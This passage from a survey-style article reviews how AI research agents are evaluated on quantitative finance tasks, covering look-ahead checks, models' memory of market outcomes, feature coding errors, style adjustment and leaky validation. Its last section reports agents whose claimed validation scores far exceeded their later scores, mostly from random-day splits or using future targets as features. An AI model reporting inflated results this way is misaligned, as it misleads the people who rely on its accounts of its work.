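The same idea suits quantitative research even better, because a frozen factor is an ordinary program and should give the same output every time. An evaluator can randomise all data after a given moment, run the program again and check whether the scores it gives each stock have changed. For factors computed at the open, the randomisation must start just before the open. Starting it at the end of the day would leave that day's closing price intact and miss factors that use it, which is one of the most common errors. Zhang and colleagues list the lack of such a day-by-day test among their limitations, and describe their result as finding no evidence of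 look-ahead.

Random futures cannot reveal a wrong date in the original data. If a supplier stores a revised company figure under the date of the first announcement, the figure counts as past data and the randomisation leaves it unchanged. Random futures also cannot reveal knowledge already written into a program. A strategy with a built-in list of the best stocks of 2024 would pass every version of this test, because its output doesn't depend on the prices that the evaluator replaced. The agent could have got that list from a leaked file or from the language model's own memory.

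### What models remember about markets

The simplest way to test what a model remembers is to question it without giving it any data. Wang asked GPT-5.6 Luna how particular US stocks had moved over 20-day windows in 2022, and the rank correlation between its answers and the real moves was 0.69. For windows after its training cut-off, the date at which its training data end, the correlation was 0.25, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.55. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 0.52 for 2022, while the much smaller Llama 3.2 3B reached only 0.06. The best RankIC among the strategies in *Quant-Arena* was 0.10. The two measures aren't identical, but a strategy that could draw on even a small part of such a memory would appear to perform exceptionally well.

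However, a model that remembers an outcome may not use that memory when it forecasts. When GPT-5.6 Luna forecast from market data, showing it the real company names did not improve its forecasts.

Wang (2026), in *The Only Edge Was Memorized in Training*, tested whether language models rely on memory when they make trading decisions. The models decided whether to buy or bet against a stock shortly before each of 598 earnings announcements in 2020, 2022 and 2026. Every model made each decision twice, once with the company's name and dates and once with both disguised. Wang then split the results at each model's training cut-off. If the names and dates help only on announcements from before the cut-off, the model probably memorized their outcomes.

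An agent based on Gemini 3.5 Flash showed this pattern clearly. After adjusting for market and style exposure, names raised its return per announcement by 0.30% before the cut-off and lowered it by 0.22% afterwards. The 95% intervals for these two effects, 0.17% to 0.46% and −0.45% to 0.00%, do not overlap. For the other three models in this comparison, names never changed the return by more than 0.07%.

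A second test gave GPT-5.6 Luna only the stock's ticker and the dates. It correctly predicted the direction of the price reaction for 59.2% of the announcements before its cut-off and 53.3% of those after it. The first figure is well above chance, but the drop is less certain because only 137 announcements came after the cut-off, which gives the second figure a standard error of about 4 percentage points. More tellingly, Luna was right 57.9% of the time over the whole sample with only the ticker and dates, while no agent that read the headlines and other inputs did better than 54.5%.

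Liu and colleagues find a similar advantage for older events across a wider range of tasks. They compared forecasts dated before June 2024, when the outcomes could have been in the training data, with forecasts dated after July 2025. Three models each forecast relative returns, reactions to events and company results in China, the US and Hong Kong, and scores were higher for the earlier period in 25 of the 27 comparisons. The gap was largest for the results of Chinese companies, at 0.35 to 0.45. It was only 0.06 to 0.11 for ranking Chinese stocks by return, the task closest to factor research, probably because a company's profit is a published number that a model can memorise, whereas few articles list the relative returns of a group of stocks. The earlier period may also have been easier to forecast, and this design cannot separate that effect from memory.

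*From Knowing to Doing* (Zhu, Zhao et al., 2026) keeps the period the same and changes what the model can recognise. Its benchmark, KTD-Fin, covers 300 large Chinese stocks and has four versions: real names and dates, hidden names, hidden dates, or both hidden. The agent sees only prices and figures derived from them. With real names, Step-3.5-Flash justified buying Kweichow Moutai by calling it a "liquor leader", and mentioned another stock's jump on a particular October day, which was not in the figures. With names and dates hidden, it wrote only about returns, rankings and volatility.

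The effect on its results was much smaller. When the model received only stock identifiers, it traded when they were real, with a median loss of 0.16%, and stayed in cash when they were disguised. With its full set of research tools, it lost 2.11% with real names and 1.83% with disguised ones. Memory changed how this model explained its trades but did not make them more profitable. Zhu and colleagues ran all four versions on only this model.

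*Does Training on Future Data Pay?* (2026) tests forecasting models that read numbers instead of text. The models share the same design, but each is trained on data up to the end of a different year. Adding a year of training data that ends before the forecast date adds only legitimate history, while adding the next year includes data from the future. Comparing the two steps isolates the effect of future data, which did not necessarily improve backtested performance. Overlap between the sealed period and the training data is therefore a reason to doubt a good score, but doesn't prove it false.

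### Four remedies and their costs

Evaluators change the data or the period because telling a model to ignore what it knows is unreliable. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier forecasting experiments in which such instructions failed.

**Testing after the cut-off.** A model cannot have memorised prices from after its training ended. Liu and colleagues' results also suggest that testing on such prices comes close to live testing if the evaluator controls web access well. However, little data remains after the cut-off. A Sharpe ratio of 2 is hard to reach by luck over the two years of *Report2Alpha-Bench*, but over four months it corresponds to a t-statistic of only about 1.2, which occurs by luck quite often. In Wang's earnings study, only 75 announcements in the main sample came after every model's cut-off, so an agent would have to call more than 62.7% of them correctly for a significant result,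 compared with 54.2% for the full sample.

The clean window also moves whenever a company releases a new model. To give all their models a common window, Liu and colleagues used older ones, such as GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5.4, so their rankings are weak evidence about the models people use in late 2026. Official cut-offs are also inexact. *FINCOSMOS* (2026), a benchmark in which agents find their own market data, cites research showing that a model's knowledge can effectively end months before the date its vendor reports. An evaluator who trusts the official date then errs on the safe side but loses months of usable data.

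**Disguising the data.** Hiding names and dates lets an evaluator test agents on long periods of real history. Zhu and colleagues tested how well this disguise works by giving ten language models 200 disguised snapshots and asking them to identify the stock and the date. The best model had the right stock among its five guesses 10.2% of the time, and no model got both the stock and the approximate date in more than 1.5% of cases. These results suggest that models can seldom identify the data from memory alone. An agent with a database of real prices would find it easier, because the disguised figures still come from the true price series and the agent could search for a match.

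Bencsik and colleagues blur their data further by sorting every feature into ten bins and every target into five, which makes exact matching much harder. But they did not test whether an agent could recognise a period from its features, and a market crash might be recognisable even in binned data.

Disguising the data also removes part of the research task. An agent that does not know whether a row describes wheat or government bonds cannot reason about harvests or interest rates. It can still fit a model well, but it is less able to form a good economic hypothesis or reject a pattern that makes no economic sense. Hiding names also doesn't block everything a model may remember. A general memory that stocks with recent gains did well in 2025 would help with anonymous Chinese stocks, provided the agent knew or guessed the year.

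**Simulating the data.** An evaluator can generate artificial prices with a known relationship built in, such as a small rebound after heavy selling. No model can have read about these prices, and unlike with real data, the evaluator knows the correct answer. The evaluator can therefore check whether the agent found the built-in relationship and how many false ones it reported. SynthFin, a trading benchmark for language models, is fully synthetic. However, the agent can only discover what the designer put in. Real markets have crowded trades, changing rules and relationships that fade, and an agent that does well in a simple simulation may have learned little about handling them.

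**Inventing a future.** *FORESIGHT-9* (Luo, Hong and colleagues, 2026) extends real data from July 2026 to the end of 2035 in nine scenarios. These include a blockade of the Strait of Hormuz, a return of inflation and a bank run driven by algorithms. A team of AI agents wrote the scenarios and debated their plausibility. The agents being tested can trade 15 assets, including share indices, commodities and cryptocurrencies, and see data only up to the current day of the scenario. Luo and colleagues tested two existing agent systems, each with two language models, in all nine scenarios, for 36 runs.

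A very simple rule, which put the same amount into each asset and restored the equal split every ten trading days, beat 31 of the 36 runs. It returned an average of 70.2% over the nine futures. The best combination of system and model averaged 77.8% but lost to the rule in five futures, and the other three combinations averaged between 29.7% and 49.4%. One run gained 86.3% even though its library of factors had become empty and its holdings had drifted towards equal amounts. Its profit is therefore weak evidence of good research, and the simple rule earned 93.2% in the same future.

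An equal split that nobody ever restored did much worse. It returned 22.0% on average and beat only 3 of the 36 runs. Luo and colleagues warn that the way they built the price paths may favour regular rebalancing, and their formula shows why. Each scenario consists of several stages with fixed prices at the start and end. Between them, the logarithm of the price on day u of a stage that lasts T days is

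ℓ_u = (1 − u/T) ℓ_0 + (u/T) ℓ_T + σ (B_u − (u/T) B_T)

Here ℓ_0 and ℓ_T are the fixed values at the two ends, B is a random walk and σ sets the size of the fluctuations. The last term is zero on the first and last day, so a price that has risen above the straight line between the two ends must fall back to it by the end of the stage. A rule that keeps selling what has gone up and buying what has gone down profits from this automatically. The comparison shows that these agents failed to exploit a pattern that a trivial rule could exploit, but regular rebalancing might not beat 31 of 36 agents in a real market.

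Luo and colleagues also replayed each agent's final strategy on 2020–2026, the history the agent had learned it from. The system that ranked first on that history did so in only one of the nine futures. Because there were only four combinations to rank and the futures were so artificial, this result is more a reason for caution about historical rankings than a measurement of how much memory contributes to them.

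An evaluator can freeze a strategy today and wait to see how it performs in the market, which is realistic and leaves the model no outcomes to remember. This takes time, and the same test can't be repeated for a model released next year because those trading days will have already passed.

### What "unseen" means in the main benchmarks

The sealed periods of *Quant-Arena* (2024) and *Report2Alpha-Bench* (2024–2025) probably fall before the training cut-offs of many of the models tested. Wang lists vendors' stated cut-offs for several related models, including February 2026 for GPT-5.6 Luna and June 2026 for Claude Haiku 5.5. The GPT-6.1 models in *Report2Alpha-Bench* and Claude Opus 5.5 in *Quant-Arena* are unlikely to have much earlier cut-offs. It is less certain that 2025 falls before the cut-offs of the DeepSeek and Muse Spark models. Gemini 3.5 Flash has a cut-off of January 2025, so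 a model in use in 2026 can have training data that covers 2024 but almost none of 2025.

"Unseen" in these two benchmarks therefore means that the agent received no results from the sealed period during its research. The model may still have known something about those years. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that pretraining may have included the brokerage reports themselves and later reports on how such factors performed in 2024 and 2025.

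A frozen program cannot draw on the model's memory when it runs, so that memory could have affected the scores only through the program's design, for example through the choice of hypotheses. The gap that opened between Zhang and colleagues' four models on later data could come from better research, but also from a better memory of what worked in 2024 and 2025.

There are two reasons to doubt that memory is the main explanation. First, the scorer removes returns from common styles, so a vague memory that recent winners did well in 2025 would add little to the score. Second, the two GPT models were far ahead after seven rounds but had no clear advantage in the first, when their factor pools averaged 31.0 and 17.0 points, against 28.1 and 25.5 for the other two models. If the GPT models had known which factors would work, they should have had some of that advantage from the start. This comparison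 is not conclusive, because the first round consists largely of coding the report's own formula.

*Quant-Arena* has less of this protection because its quality formula rewards returns above the market's without removing the effect of styles. Its best-scoring agent spent most of 2024 in cash. A rule the agent found in the 2022–2023 data could have produced that timing, but so could a memory of when Chinese stocks rose. Anyone with access to the program could check it for specific dates, which would be the crudest use of such a memory.

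Outsiders cannot compare the sealed years in the Everesteer study with the models' training cut-offs, because the company hides the dates. The claim that the models have not seen those years therefore depends on the data being disguised.

*Quant-Arena* and *Report2Alpha-Bench* could remove much of the doubt, without calling a language model again, by running their frozen programs on prices from after the day each program was frozen. No model can have memorised those prices, whatever its cut-off. Zhang and colleagues suggest adding a test window after all the models' cut-offs. The first months would provide little evidence, for the reasons above, but the evidence would grow with every month of trading. A weaker result would not prove that memory had helped, since factors also lose strength with age. If the models kept the same ranking, though, memory would be a poor explanation for the differences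 between them.

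## Constructing features and checking that they are right

The rebound hypothesis is that stocks that fell over the past week on unusually heavy trading tend to recover. To turn this into a feature, an agent has to settle several details, such as whether a week means five trading days or seven calendar days, how much trading is unusual, and what to do with a stock that did not trade on two of those days. It also has to pick the right columns of data. When a company splits each of its shares into two, the price halves overnight and the number of shares traded roughly doubles, although no shareholder has lost anything. A feature that uses unadjusted prices and volumes would rank this stock among the best rebound candidates, and the program would run without an error.

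At this step, an evaluator can check whether the code runs, whether it computes the stated idea, whether it uses only past data, and whether the feature predicts anything that well-known features do not.

### Comparing generated code with a reference

*BacktestBench* tests whether code computes the right thing by comparing its results with those of a correct program. It starts with 80 small functions, each of which computes an indicator and signals when to buy or sell. It combines up to four buying rules with up to four selling rules and runs the resulting strategies on Chinese stock data from 2020 to 2025. Five language models describe the code in ordinary language, and a description enters the benchmark only if the other four models all agree that it matches the code and makes financial sense. The benchmark contains 18,246 questions with known answers. Some ask for a performance figure,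 such as a strategy's Sharpe ratio, and others ask which of several stocks, parameter values or strategies gave the best result.

The best of 23 models, Gemini 3 Pro, answered 67.4% of the questions correctly. It chose the right stock 90.4% of the time but got only 51.7% of the performance figures right. Part of this gap comes from the grading, since a figure counts as correct only if it is within 0.001 of the reference. The benchmark annualises with 252 trading days, so a program that used 250 would report a Sharpe ratio of 1.000 as 0.996 and fail. It would still pick the right stock, because the error scales every candidate's ratio equally.

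Volatility and the Sharpe ratio were the hardest metrics to get right. GLM 4.7, the best open model, got 54.5% of the maximum drawdowns right but only 22.4% of the volatilities. A program can find a drawdown by tracking the highest value so far, whereas volatility depends on conventions about returns, divisors and annualisation that are easy to get slightly wrong. The results also show that code running without errors is weak evidence that its output is correct. Kimi Linear 48B's database queries ran 99.2% of the time, but only 0.19% of its performance figures were correct.

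Models did better when they had standard formulas for the indicators and wrote the database query themselves than when the developers gave them a correct query but no formulas. This suggests that an agent building features should write down the formula before writing the code.

*QuantEval* (Kang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) sets a harder coding task, though only 60 of its 1,575 items test coding and the rest are questions about financial knowledge and calculations. A model must turn a description into a complete strategy for a fixed backtesting framework, which runs it on 15 US stocks and funds from 2010 to 2025. Code counts as non-executable if it crashes, lacks a required function, uses future data or breaks a risk limit. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro produced executable code for 65% of the tasks, GPT-5 for 53% and human experts for 100%. Nine of the ten open models scored 0%.

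These models date from 2025, and much of their difficulty came from the framework. Missing or mismatched functions and misuse of the framework's commands broke 36% of GPT-5's programs. When Kang and colleagues supplied a skeleton and asked only for the trading logic, the share of GPT-5's programs that could run rose from 51.7% to 78.3%. A low score on this task therefore partly reflects unfamiliarity with this framework.

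Code that ran often gave the wrong results. GPT-5's annual returns differed from the reference by 7.5 percentage points on average. The experts' returns differed by 1.5 points even though they worked from the same descriptions, so a small difference may come from a vague description instead of a mistake. The smaller model Qwen3-30B-A3B had an average error of 2.7 points, but that covers only the five strategies it got to run. One strategy that Kang and colleagues give as an example of failure had a backtest that covered a single day and returned 203%, or 48,827% annualised.

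*AlphaForgeBench* helps separate a model's ability to implement a trading idea from its ability to come up with one. It includes 270 requests, out of 903, written at three levels of detail. The first level states every rule, the second leaves out important parameters, and the third gives only an investment goal. Six models each answered every request several times, and more than 96% of their strategies ran. The models' average Sharpe ratios ranged from 0.53 to 0.56 on the first level and from 0.33 to 0.73 on the third. DeepSeek V3.2 came first on the first level and last on the third. The similar results on the first level suggest that all six models implemented the rules correctly, although the results would also be similar if every model had misread a rule in the same way.

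None of these results shows that a feature will work on later data. The strategies in *BacktestBench* are random combinations of indicators, so the correct answer may be a large loss, and a model gets full marks for computing it. Some questions ask which parameter value worked best over a past period. This tests calculation fairly, but a researcher who adopted that value would be choosing it partly for its past luck. Kang and colleagues likewise reward agreement with the reference strategy, whether or not that strategy is good.

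*AlphaForgeBench* scores profits over the whole of 2021–2025, with no period held back as unseen data. Its strategies can hold only one asset or cash, so staying invested does well whenever the asset rises. When given only a goal, Gemini 3 Pro had the highest returns, the highest volatility and the largest drawdowns, which is what more time in the market would produce.

### Checks during a research run

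Agents in a complete research run have an advantage over the models in most of these tests because they can execute and repair their code. In *Report2Alpha-Bench*, agents also receive a guide to the data, the available functions, and when each kind of data becomes known.

With this help, coding failures almost disappeared. After repairs, 0.0% of hypotheses from GPT-6.1 Terra still failed the engineering checks, compared with 0.2% from GPT-6.1 Sol, 0.6% from DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and 6.4% from Muse Spark 1.3. Zhang and colleagues also counted debugging loops, meaning runs with a combined total of at least three failed checks and resubmissions of unchanged code. Muse Spark had three such runs and DeepSeek had two. Reliable coding did not guarantee good research. DeepSeek and Sol both had failure rates below 1% after repairs, but DeepSeek scored 35.8 on average and Sol scored 74.7.

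Zhang and colleagues tested whether agents had understood the reports by having a language model list the two to six core methods of each report and look for them in the agents' research plans. All 28 plans contained every method. The test is lenient because a plan gets credit for naming a method and its place in the report, whatever the later code does. No human has reviewed the language model's judgements. Three of the seven reports leave out key parameters, so for those the agents had no complete formula to follow. The language model found no misread reports and no wrong data fields in the final work. In one run, Muse Spark's summary of its earlier work mixed up some fields, but the agent later corrected this.

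Some systems that find factors automatically include a stricter check. QuantaAlpha, one of those compared in *FactorBench* (2026), has semantic-consistency checks meant to keep the hypothesis, formula and code in agreement. But if the same language model writes and judges the code, it may repeat its own misreading. It would also help to run each feature on a few invented stocks, including one with a share split, for which the correct values are easy to work out by hand.

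### When later information gets into a feature

The most damaging coding error in *Report2Alpha-Bench* passed every engineering check. While working on a report about the behaviour of large investors, Muse Spark wrote a filter to exclude stocks that nobody could trade. The filter should have used the previous day's data, but it used the same day's. Because the program computes factors at the market's open, every factor depended on a closing price that did not yet exist.

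A stock filter that uses data from after trading begins can distort a test, even though the filter does not itself predict returns. The scorer's own filter, for example, excludes stocks that closed at their price limit, the largest daily move the exchange allows, on either of the previous two days. If such a filter used today's close, it would remove some of today's biggest winners and losers before trading began.

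The error affected all 210 candidates in the run. Ten of them had high enough Sharpe ratios and low enough correlations to enter the factor pool, but the look-ahead check removed them all and the run scored 0. The other three models scored 53.8, 62.9 and 94.3 on the same report. Muse Spark averaged 26.2 over the seven reports, and would have averaged about 8 to 13 points more if it had matched any of the other models on this one.

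An error in shared code can spread this far because Zhang and colleagues tell agents to start a revised factor by copying the code of the factor it builds on. Muse Spark found the problem itself, but only when it chose its final submission, after seven rounds of misleading feedback. The official look-ahead check also runs after the research has ended. If it ran with the engineering checks, an agent could fix the error in the first round.

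A simple code search for data not yet known at the open would reject too many candidates. Of the 3,897 candidates in all runs, 627 appeared to read such data from the current day. In 417 of these, the date actually referred to the previous trading day, and the other 210 came from Muse Spark.

A feature can also rely on information that is missing when the model makes predictions. In one run of the study by Bencsik and colleagues, Claude Haiku 4.5 used the extra targets in the training file as features. All the targets describe later outcomes, so the extra ones predicted the main one extremely well in the training data, and the agent reported a validation correlation of 0.87. The targets are blank in the later file, where the model's RankIC was 0.017. A correlation of 0.87 is far above normal values in finance and should have prompted the agent to look for a mistake.

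### Removing what common styles explain

A feature can be free of all these errors and still add nothing new. In 2025, Chinese stocks that had recently risen tended to keep rising, so a feature that happened to favour them looked good that year, whatever idea it was based on. Zhang and colleagues remove the effect of such style exposures, which are leanings toward common traits such as small size or recent gains.

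They first adjust the factor itself. Each day they remove the part of its values that varies with six styles: size, value (how cheap a stock is relative to measures such as its accounting value), momentum (recent gains), beta (sensitivity to the whole market), residual volatility and liquidity. They then adjust the returns that they use to judge the factor, by running a new regression across all stocks each day:

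r_i = c + Σ b_k X_ki + Σ g_j I_ji + e_i

Here r_i is the return of stock i and c is the part common to the whole market. X_ki measures the stock's exposure to style k, one of ten styles. I_ji is 1 if the stock belongs to industry j, one of 32 industries, and 0 otherwise. The regression finds the values of b and g that best fit the day's returns, so b_k is the return to one unit of exposure to style k that day. The remainder, e_i, is the stock's style-free return.

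An invented example with four stocks and one style, size, shows the effect:

| Stock | Exposure to small size | Return | Explained by market and size | Style-free return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2.5% | 2.0% | 0.5% |
| B | 1 | 1.5% | 2.0% | −0.5% |
| C | −1 | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.5% |
| D | −1 | −0.5% | 0.0% | −0.5% |

The average return is 1%. A factor that simply favours small companies selects A and B and earns 2%, one point above the average. But the style-free returns of A and B cancel out, so the factor earns nothing after the adjustment. A factor that selects A and C earns 1.5%, and the adjustment leaves its half-point lead over the average unchanged, so it now ranks above the first factor.

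The return is zero because an ordinary least-squares regression always leaves remainders that are uncorrelated with the exposures, so Σ X_ki e_i = 0 for every style. A portfolio that holds stocks in proportion to their smallness or recent gains therefore has a style-free return of zero every day, whether the style did well or badly. The actual scorer sorts stocks into ten equal groups, for which the return is only approximately zero. For example, if the very smallest companies rise much more than other small ones, a straight-line regression leaves part of that difference in the remainders. This is one reason to adjust the factor's values too, which Zhang and colleagues do with a nonlinear method.

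The regression uses returns that no trader could know in the morning, but this is not look-ahead because they affect only the grading, not the calculation of the factor.

The list of styles still determines what counts as new. Researchers have known for decades that stocks that have recently fallen often rebound within days, but this short-term effect is not among the six styles that Zhang and colleagues remove from factor values. The rebound strategy could therefore be counted as new. The adjustment also removes credit for some real skill, such as correctly predicting when small companies will do well.

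### Measuring whether features are distinct

Bencsik and colleagues measure novelty against particular predictions instead of a list of styles. For UNQ, the originality term in their score, they transform the agent's predictions z and the benchmark model's predictions u as for FIT, and compute for each instrument i on each day

z*_i = z_i − u_i × (Σ u_j z_j) / (Σ u_j²)

The fraction measures how much of the benchmark the agent's predictions contain, and is 1 for an exact copy. If the predictions are the benchmark plus an unrelated signal, only that signal remains, and UNQ measures how closely the signal moves with the target. Differing from the benchmark improves an agent's score only if the difference also predicts returns.

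Qian and colleagues set a weaker requirement in *Quant-Arena*. A group of similar features counts towards the diversity score if it affects the ranking of stocks, even if the ranking gets no better. A column of random numbers is uncorrelated with the other features, so it could count as a separate group if the strategy gave it enough weight. An agent would gain little from this, because diversity is a small part of the research-period score and random numbers would tend to reduce returns, which matter more.

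### Choosing among ready-made features

In the standalone experiments by Bencsik and colleagues, Prompt 1, the signed equal-weight model, leaves agents little to decide except which of the 178 supplied features to use. The agents kept a median of 22 features. Four of the 20 runs received identical scores because the agents had all ranked the features by their correlation with the target in the training data, kept about 20, given each a plus or minus sign and averaged them.

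Under the later prompts, agents mostly stopped selecting features. Of the 157 runs that declared their features, 139 kept all 178. This change is reasonable because ridge regression and boosted trees can learn to give a useless feature almost no influence. An equal-weight average gives it as much influence as the best feature, so the agent has to leave it out. The best ridge models used all 178 features but shrank their weights very strongly.

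The extra features made little difference to accuracy. Across the four Claude models, the median RankIC was 0.105 to 0.115 with the equal-weight model and 0.112 to 0.116 with ridge regression. But results varied much less between runs with ridge regression. The typical standard deviation between runs of the same Claude model fell from 0.019 to 0.003, although Haiku accounts for most of that drop. The two prompts also differ in how the model weights its features and how the agent must validate the model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of feature selection. It does suggest that picking features one by one makes results depend more on luck, which a model with strong shrinkage can avoid.

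Selecting features by their past correlation also assumes that features that worked in the past will keep working. At the company's hackathon in New York, one agent tested this by submitting single features as predictions. Their performance in the first scored round correlated at 0.46 with their performance over the 25-year training history. Past performance was therefore a useful but rough guide to which features would work, and an agent that kept only the top few would have relied heavily on features that did not repeat their past success.

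## Training a model and estimating its skill before the test

After building its features, an agent must fit a model and estimate how well it will predict unseen data. The usual method is validation, in which the agent sets aside part of the training data, fits the model on the rest and scores its predictions on the held-out part. Cross-validation repeats this several times, holding out a different part each time, and averages the scores. The agent relies on this estimate for most of its other decisions, such as how large to make the decision trees and when to stop improving the model.

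An agent can safely set aside rows at random with most kinds of data, but doing so with market data can make the estimate of skill several times too high, with no sign that anything is wrong. The true signal is so weak that the error is much larger than it. Choosing how to validate is therefore probably the hardest routine decision in this kind of modelling.

### Neighbouring days share most of their returns

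In the futures data of Bencsik and colleagues, the target for day t covers the 20 daily returns from day t+2 to day t+21. The target for the following day covers days t+3 to t+22, so the two share 19 of their 20 returns. If daily returns are independent and equally volatile, the correlation between two targets that lie k days apart is

ρ(k) = (20 − k)/20 for k up to 20, and 0 beyond that

This gives 0.95 for neighbouring trading days, 0.5 for days 10 apart, and 0 for days 20 or more apart. The real targets also adjust for volatility and rank the instruments, which changes these figures somewhat but doesn't remove the overlap.

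The features hardly change from one day to the next either. Each day, a three-month average of trading volume replaces only one of its roughly 63 daily values, and once sorted into ten bins, it often has exactly the same value as the day before. Two neighbouring rows for one instrument therefore have nearly the same inputs and nearly the same answer.

If an agent sets aside a random 20% of days for validation, 96% of those days have at least one immediate neighbour in the training data, because the chance that both neighbours are also set aside is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. A model could copy the target of the most similar training row. Whenever that row was the same instrument one day earlier, the copied target would be almost right, even though the model had learned nothing it could use next year.

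Boosted trees can do something similar, because a long series of trees can isolate small groups of rows and store their targets. A signed equal-weight model can't, since it stores only a plus or minus sign for each feature. Random validation days therefore favour flexible models, and an agent that tunes its trees on those days may choose larger trees because they memorise better.

Li (2026), in *The Impossible Trinity of Time-Series Validation*, measured the size of this error on pure noise, where no model can have any skill. Five-fold cross-validation, which sets aside each fifth of the data in turn, gave a correlation of 0.32 between predictions and outcomes when Li shuffled the days first. When each fifth was an unbroken block of time, the correlation was 0.004. Both versions trained on the same amount of data from after the validation days, so the difference came from how close those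 data were to the validation days. *Hidden Leaks in Time Series Forecasting* (2025) reports a related problem in neural networks that learn from overlapping windows of data, where the error also tended to grow with the forecasting horizon.

### Removing the overlap

Purging removes the training days whose targets overlap with those of the validation days. An embargo also removes some days after the validation period, because features often look back several weeks and the effects of a market event can linger. People also use "embargo" more loosely for the whole gap between two sets of data, as Bencsik and colleagues do.

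Suppose an agent validates on days 501 to 600 and adds an embargo of ten days:

| Days | Returns in their targets | What the agent does with them |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 481 | Up to day 502 | Trains on them |
| 482–500 | Days 484–521 | Purges them |
| 501–600 | Days 503–621 | Validates on them |
| 601–619 | Days 603–640 | Purges them |
| 620–629 | Days 622–650 | Leaves them out as an embargo |
| From 630 | From day 632 | Trains on them |

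The agent loses 48 days of training data around a 100-day validation period. With many short validation periods, these losses add up quickly.

The agent could also train only on data from before the validation period, as a trader would have to. Li proves that this has a price too:

a + b ≤ 1

Here b is the share of the data ever used for validation, and a is the smallest share any model trains on. With 25 years of data, an agent that validates on 10 must train at least one model on 15 or fewer. Cross-validation in blocks avoids this limit because it also trains on later years. Li shows that the possible harm from those later years depends on their distance from the validation days, not on their number, so a modest gap between the validation days and the later training data removes most of the harm if the market's short-term patterns fade quickly.

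A gap between the training and validation periods doesn't help with lasting changes in the market. A model trained on the years after a validation period can still learn which relationships survived, and nobody could have known that at the time.

### Results by prompt

The table gives each Claude model's median RankIC in the standalone experiments, which had five runs per model and prompt:

| Prompt | Opus 5.5 | Fable 5.1 | Sonnet 5.5 | Haiku 4.5 | Models differ at the 5% level |
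|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: signed equal-weight | 0.108 | 0.109 | 0.115 | 0.105 | No |
| 2: ridge, prescribed validation | 0.115 | 0.112 | 0.116 | 0.113 | No |
| 3: LightGBM on ranks | 0.115 | 0.107 | 0.056 | 0.061 | Yes |
| 4: any boosted trees | 0.125 | 0.130 | 0.119 | 0.100 | No |
| 5: any single model | 0.133 | 0.124 | 0.118 | 0.110 | Yes |
| 6: any targets | 0.116 | 0.125 | 0.119 | 0.116 | No |
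| 7: up to five models | 0.127 | 0.129 | 0.113 | 0.125 | No |
| 8–10 together: loosest prompts | 0.124 | 0.134 | 0.116 | 0.108 | Prompts 8 and 10 only |

These medians cover 184 of the 200 runs. Haiku wrote row numbers instead of the required identifiers in 15 of its 50 runs, and one Opus run was still training when its time ran out. Haiku's good result on Prompt 7 comes from only two valid runs.

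Agents made much the same modeling choices when given freedom. Prompts 5 to 9 let them choose the type of model, and in 99 of 100 runs they built boosted trees or a combination of such models. Prompt 6 was the first to let them learn from the 14 extra targets, but they did so in only 1 of 20 runs. Under Prompt 7, they combined several models in 19 of 20 runs, with a median of three, and in 12 of those runs they also used the extra targets.

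Agents also prefer boosted trees outside finance. In *Auto-MD-bench* (Zhou, Zou and colleagues, 2026), four agent systems built models for 15 medical prediction tasks, and boosted trees appeared in 76% to 89% of the valid experiments, depending on the system. Boosted trees are a sensible default for tabular data, but they are also the kind of model whose scores leaky validation inflates most, and agents tend to choose them.

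The two stronger models did better with looser prompts. From Prompt 1 to the three loosest prompts, Fable's median rose from 0.109 to 0.134 and Opus's from 0.108 to 0.124, while Sonnet and Haiku gained almost nothing. The evidence for differences between the models is weaker than the table suggests. Bencsik and colleagues chose their analyses after seeing the results, and the differences between models do not remain significant at the 5% level on any prompt after a correction for all 27 tests in the study. Prompt 3 comes closest, with an adjusted p-value of 0.07. On seven of the ten prompts, the choice of language model explained less than half of the variation between runs.

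A comparison with the platform part of the study is more robust. Opus's LightGBM models had an average FIT, the platform's measure of accuracy, of 0.030 in the standalone runs but only 0.024 on the platform, and this difference holds after the correction. Its signed equal-weight models averaged 0.027 in both settings. All 16 platform agents in this comparison mentioned the time remaining before the first round, and several simplified their approach to finish. None of the agents in the standalone runs mentioned time, although they had only about 40 minutes. The deadline may not be the only cause, since the platform also has different tools and a different score, but the result fits the concern that standalone tests overstate how well agents build models during a longer job.

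### What agents claimed and what they scored

Most of the prompts also asked the agent to report its validation RankIC. Subtracting the later score from this figure shows how far the agent misjudged its model. In 39 of the 162 valid runs with a reported figure, the agent overestimated its score by more than 0.2. Each of these errors was larger than any of the median scores, which never exceeded about 0.135.

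The way the agents chose their validation days explains most of them:

- Of the 28 runs that set aside random days, 26 claimed more than 0.2 too much.
- In the 115 runs that validated in time order, the median difference was −0.009, so the typical claim was slightly too low.
- Under Prompt 2, which prescribed blocks of days with a gap between training and validation, no claim was more than 0.049 too high.

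Three Haiku runs are exceptions to the second result, because they described a time-ordered split, which doesn't explain their claims. Bencsik and colleagues took the validation method from each agent's description, and some of those descriptions may be wrong. An evaluator could check them by rerunning the agent's code with a purged split.

Prompt 2 also required ridge regression, which has far less capacity to memorise individual days than boosted trees, so its result doesn't isolate the effect of the gap. The time-ordered runs suggest that most of the benefit comes from keeping the days in order. If an agent validates on the last five years of its data, or about 1,250 trading days, only the first 19 days have targets that overlap with the training targets. If the validation period were a month, nearly every day's target would overlap, and the gap would matter a lot.

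The Claude models differed more clearly in their claims than in their scores:

| Model | Runs that reported a claim | Median claim minus score | Claims more than 0.2 too high | Median minutes per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 45 | −0.004 | 5 | 11 |
| Fable 5.1 | 45 | −0.009 | 0 | 15 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 42 | +0.014 | 18 | 3 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 30 | +0.243 | 16 | 5 |

Slightly more than half of Sonnet's claims were roughly right and the rest were far too high, so its median looks harmless. Sonnet set aside random days in 18 of its 35 runs on Prompts 3 to 9, compared with 5 for Opus and none for Fable. Haiku accounts for only about five of the 28 random-day runs, so most of its large errors must have had another cause. One known cause was using the extra targets as features. A purged split would not have exposed this because those targets were available on every day of the training file.

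Several Opus and Fable agents noticed that splitting the data by random days would leak information and, without being told to, chose a split that kept neighbouring days apart. The two models that made the most large errors also finished fastest. They may have spent less time questioning their results, but four models are too few to establish a pattern.

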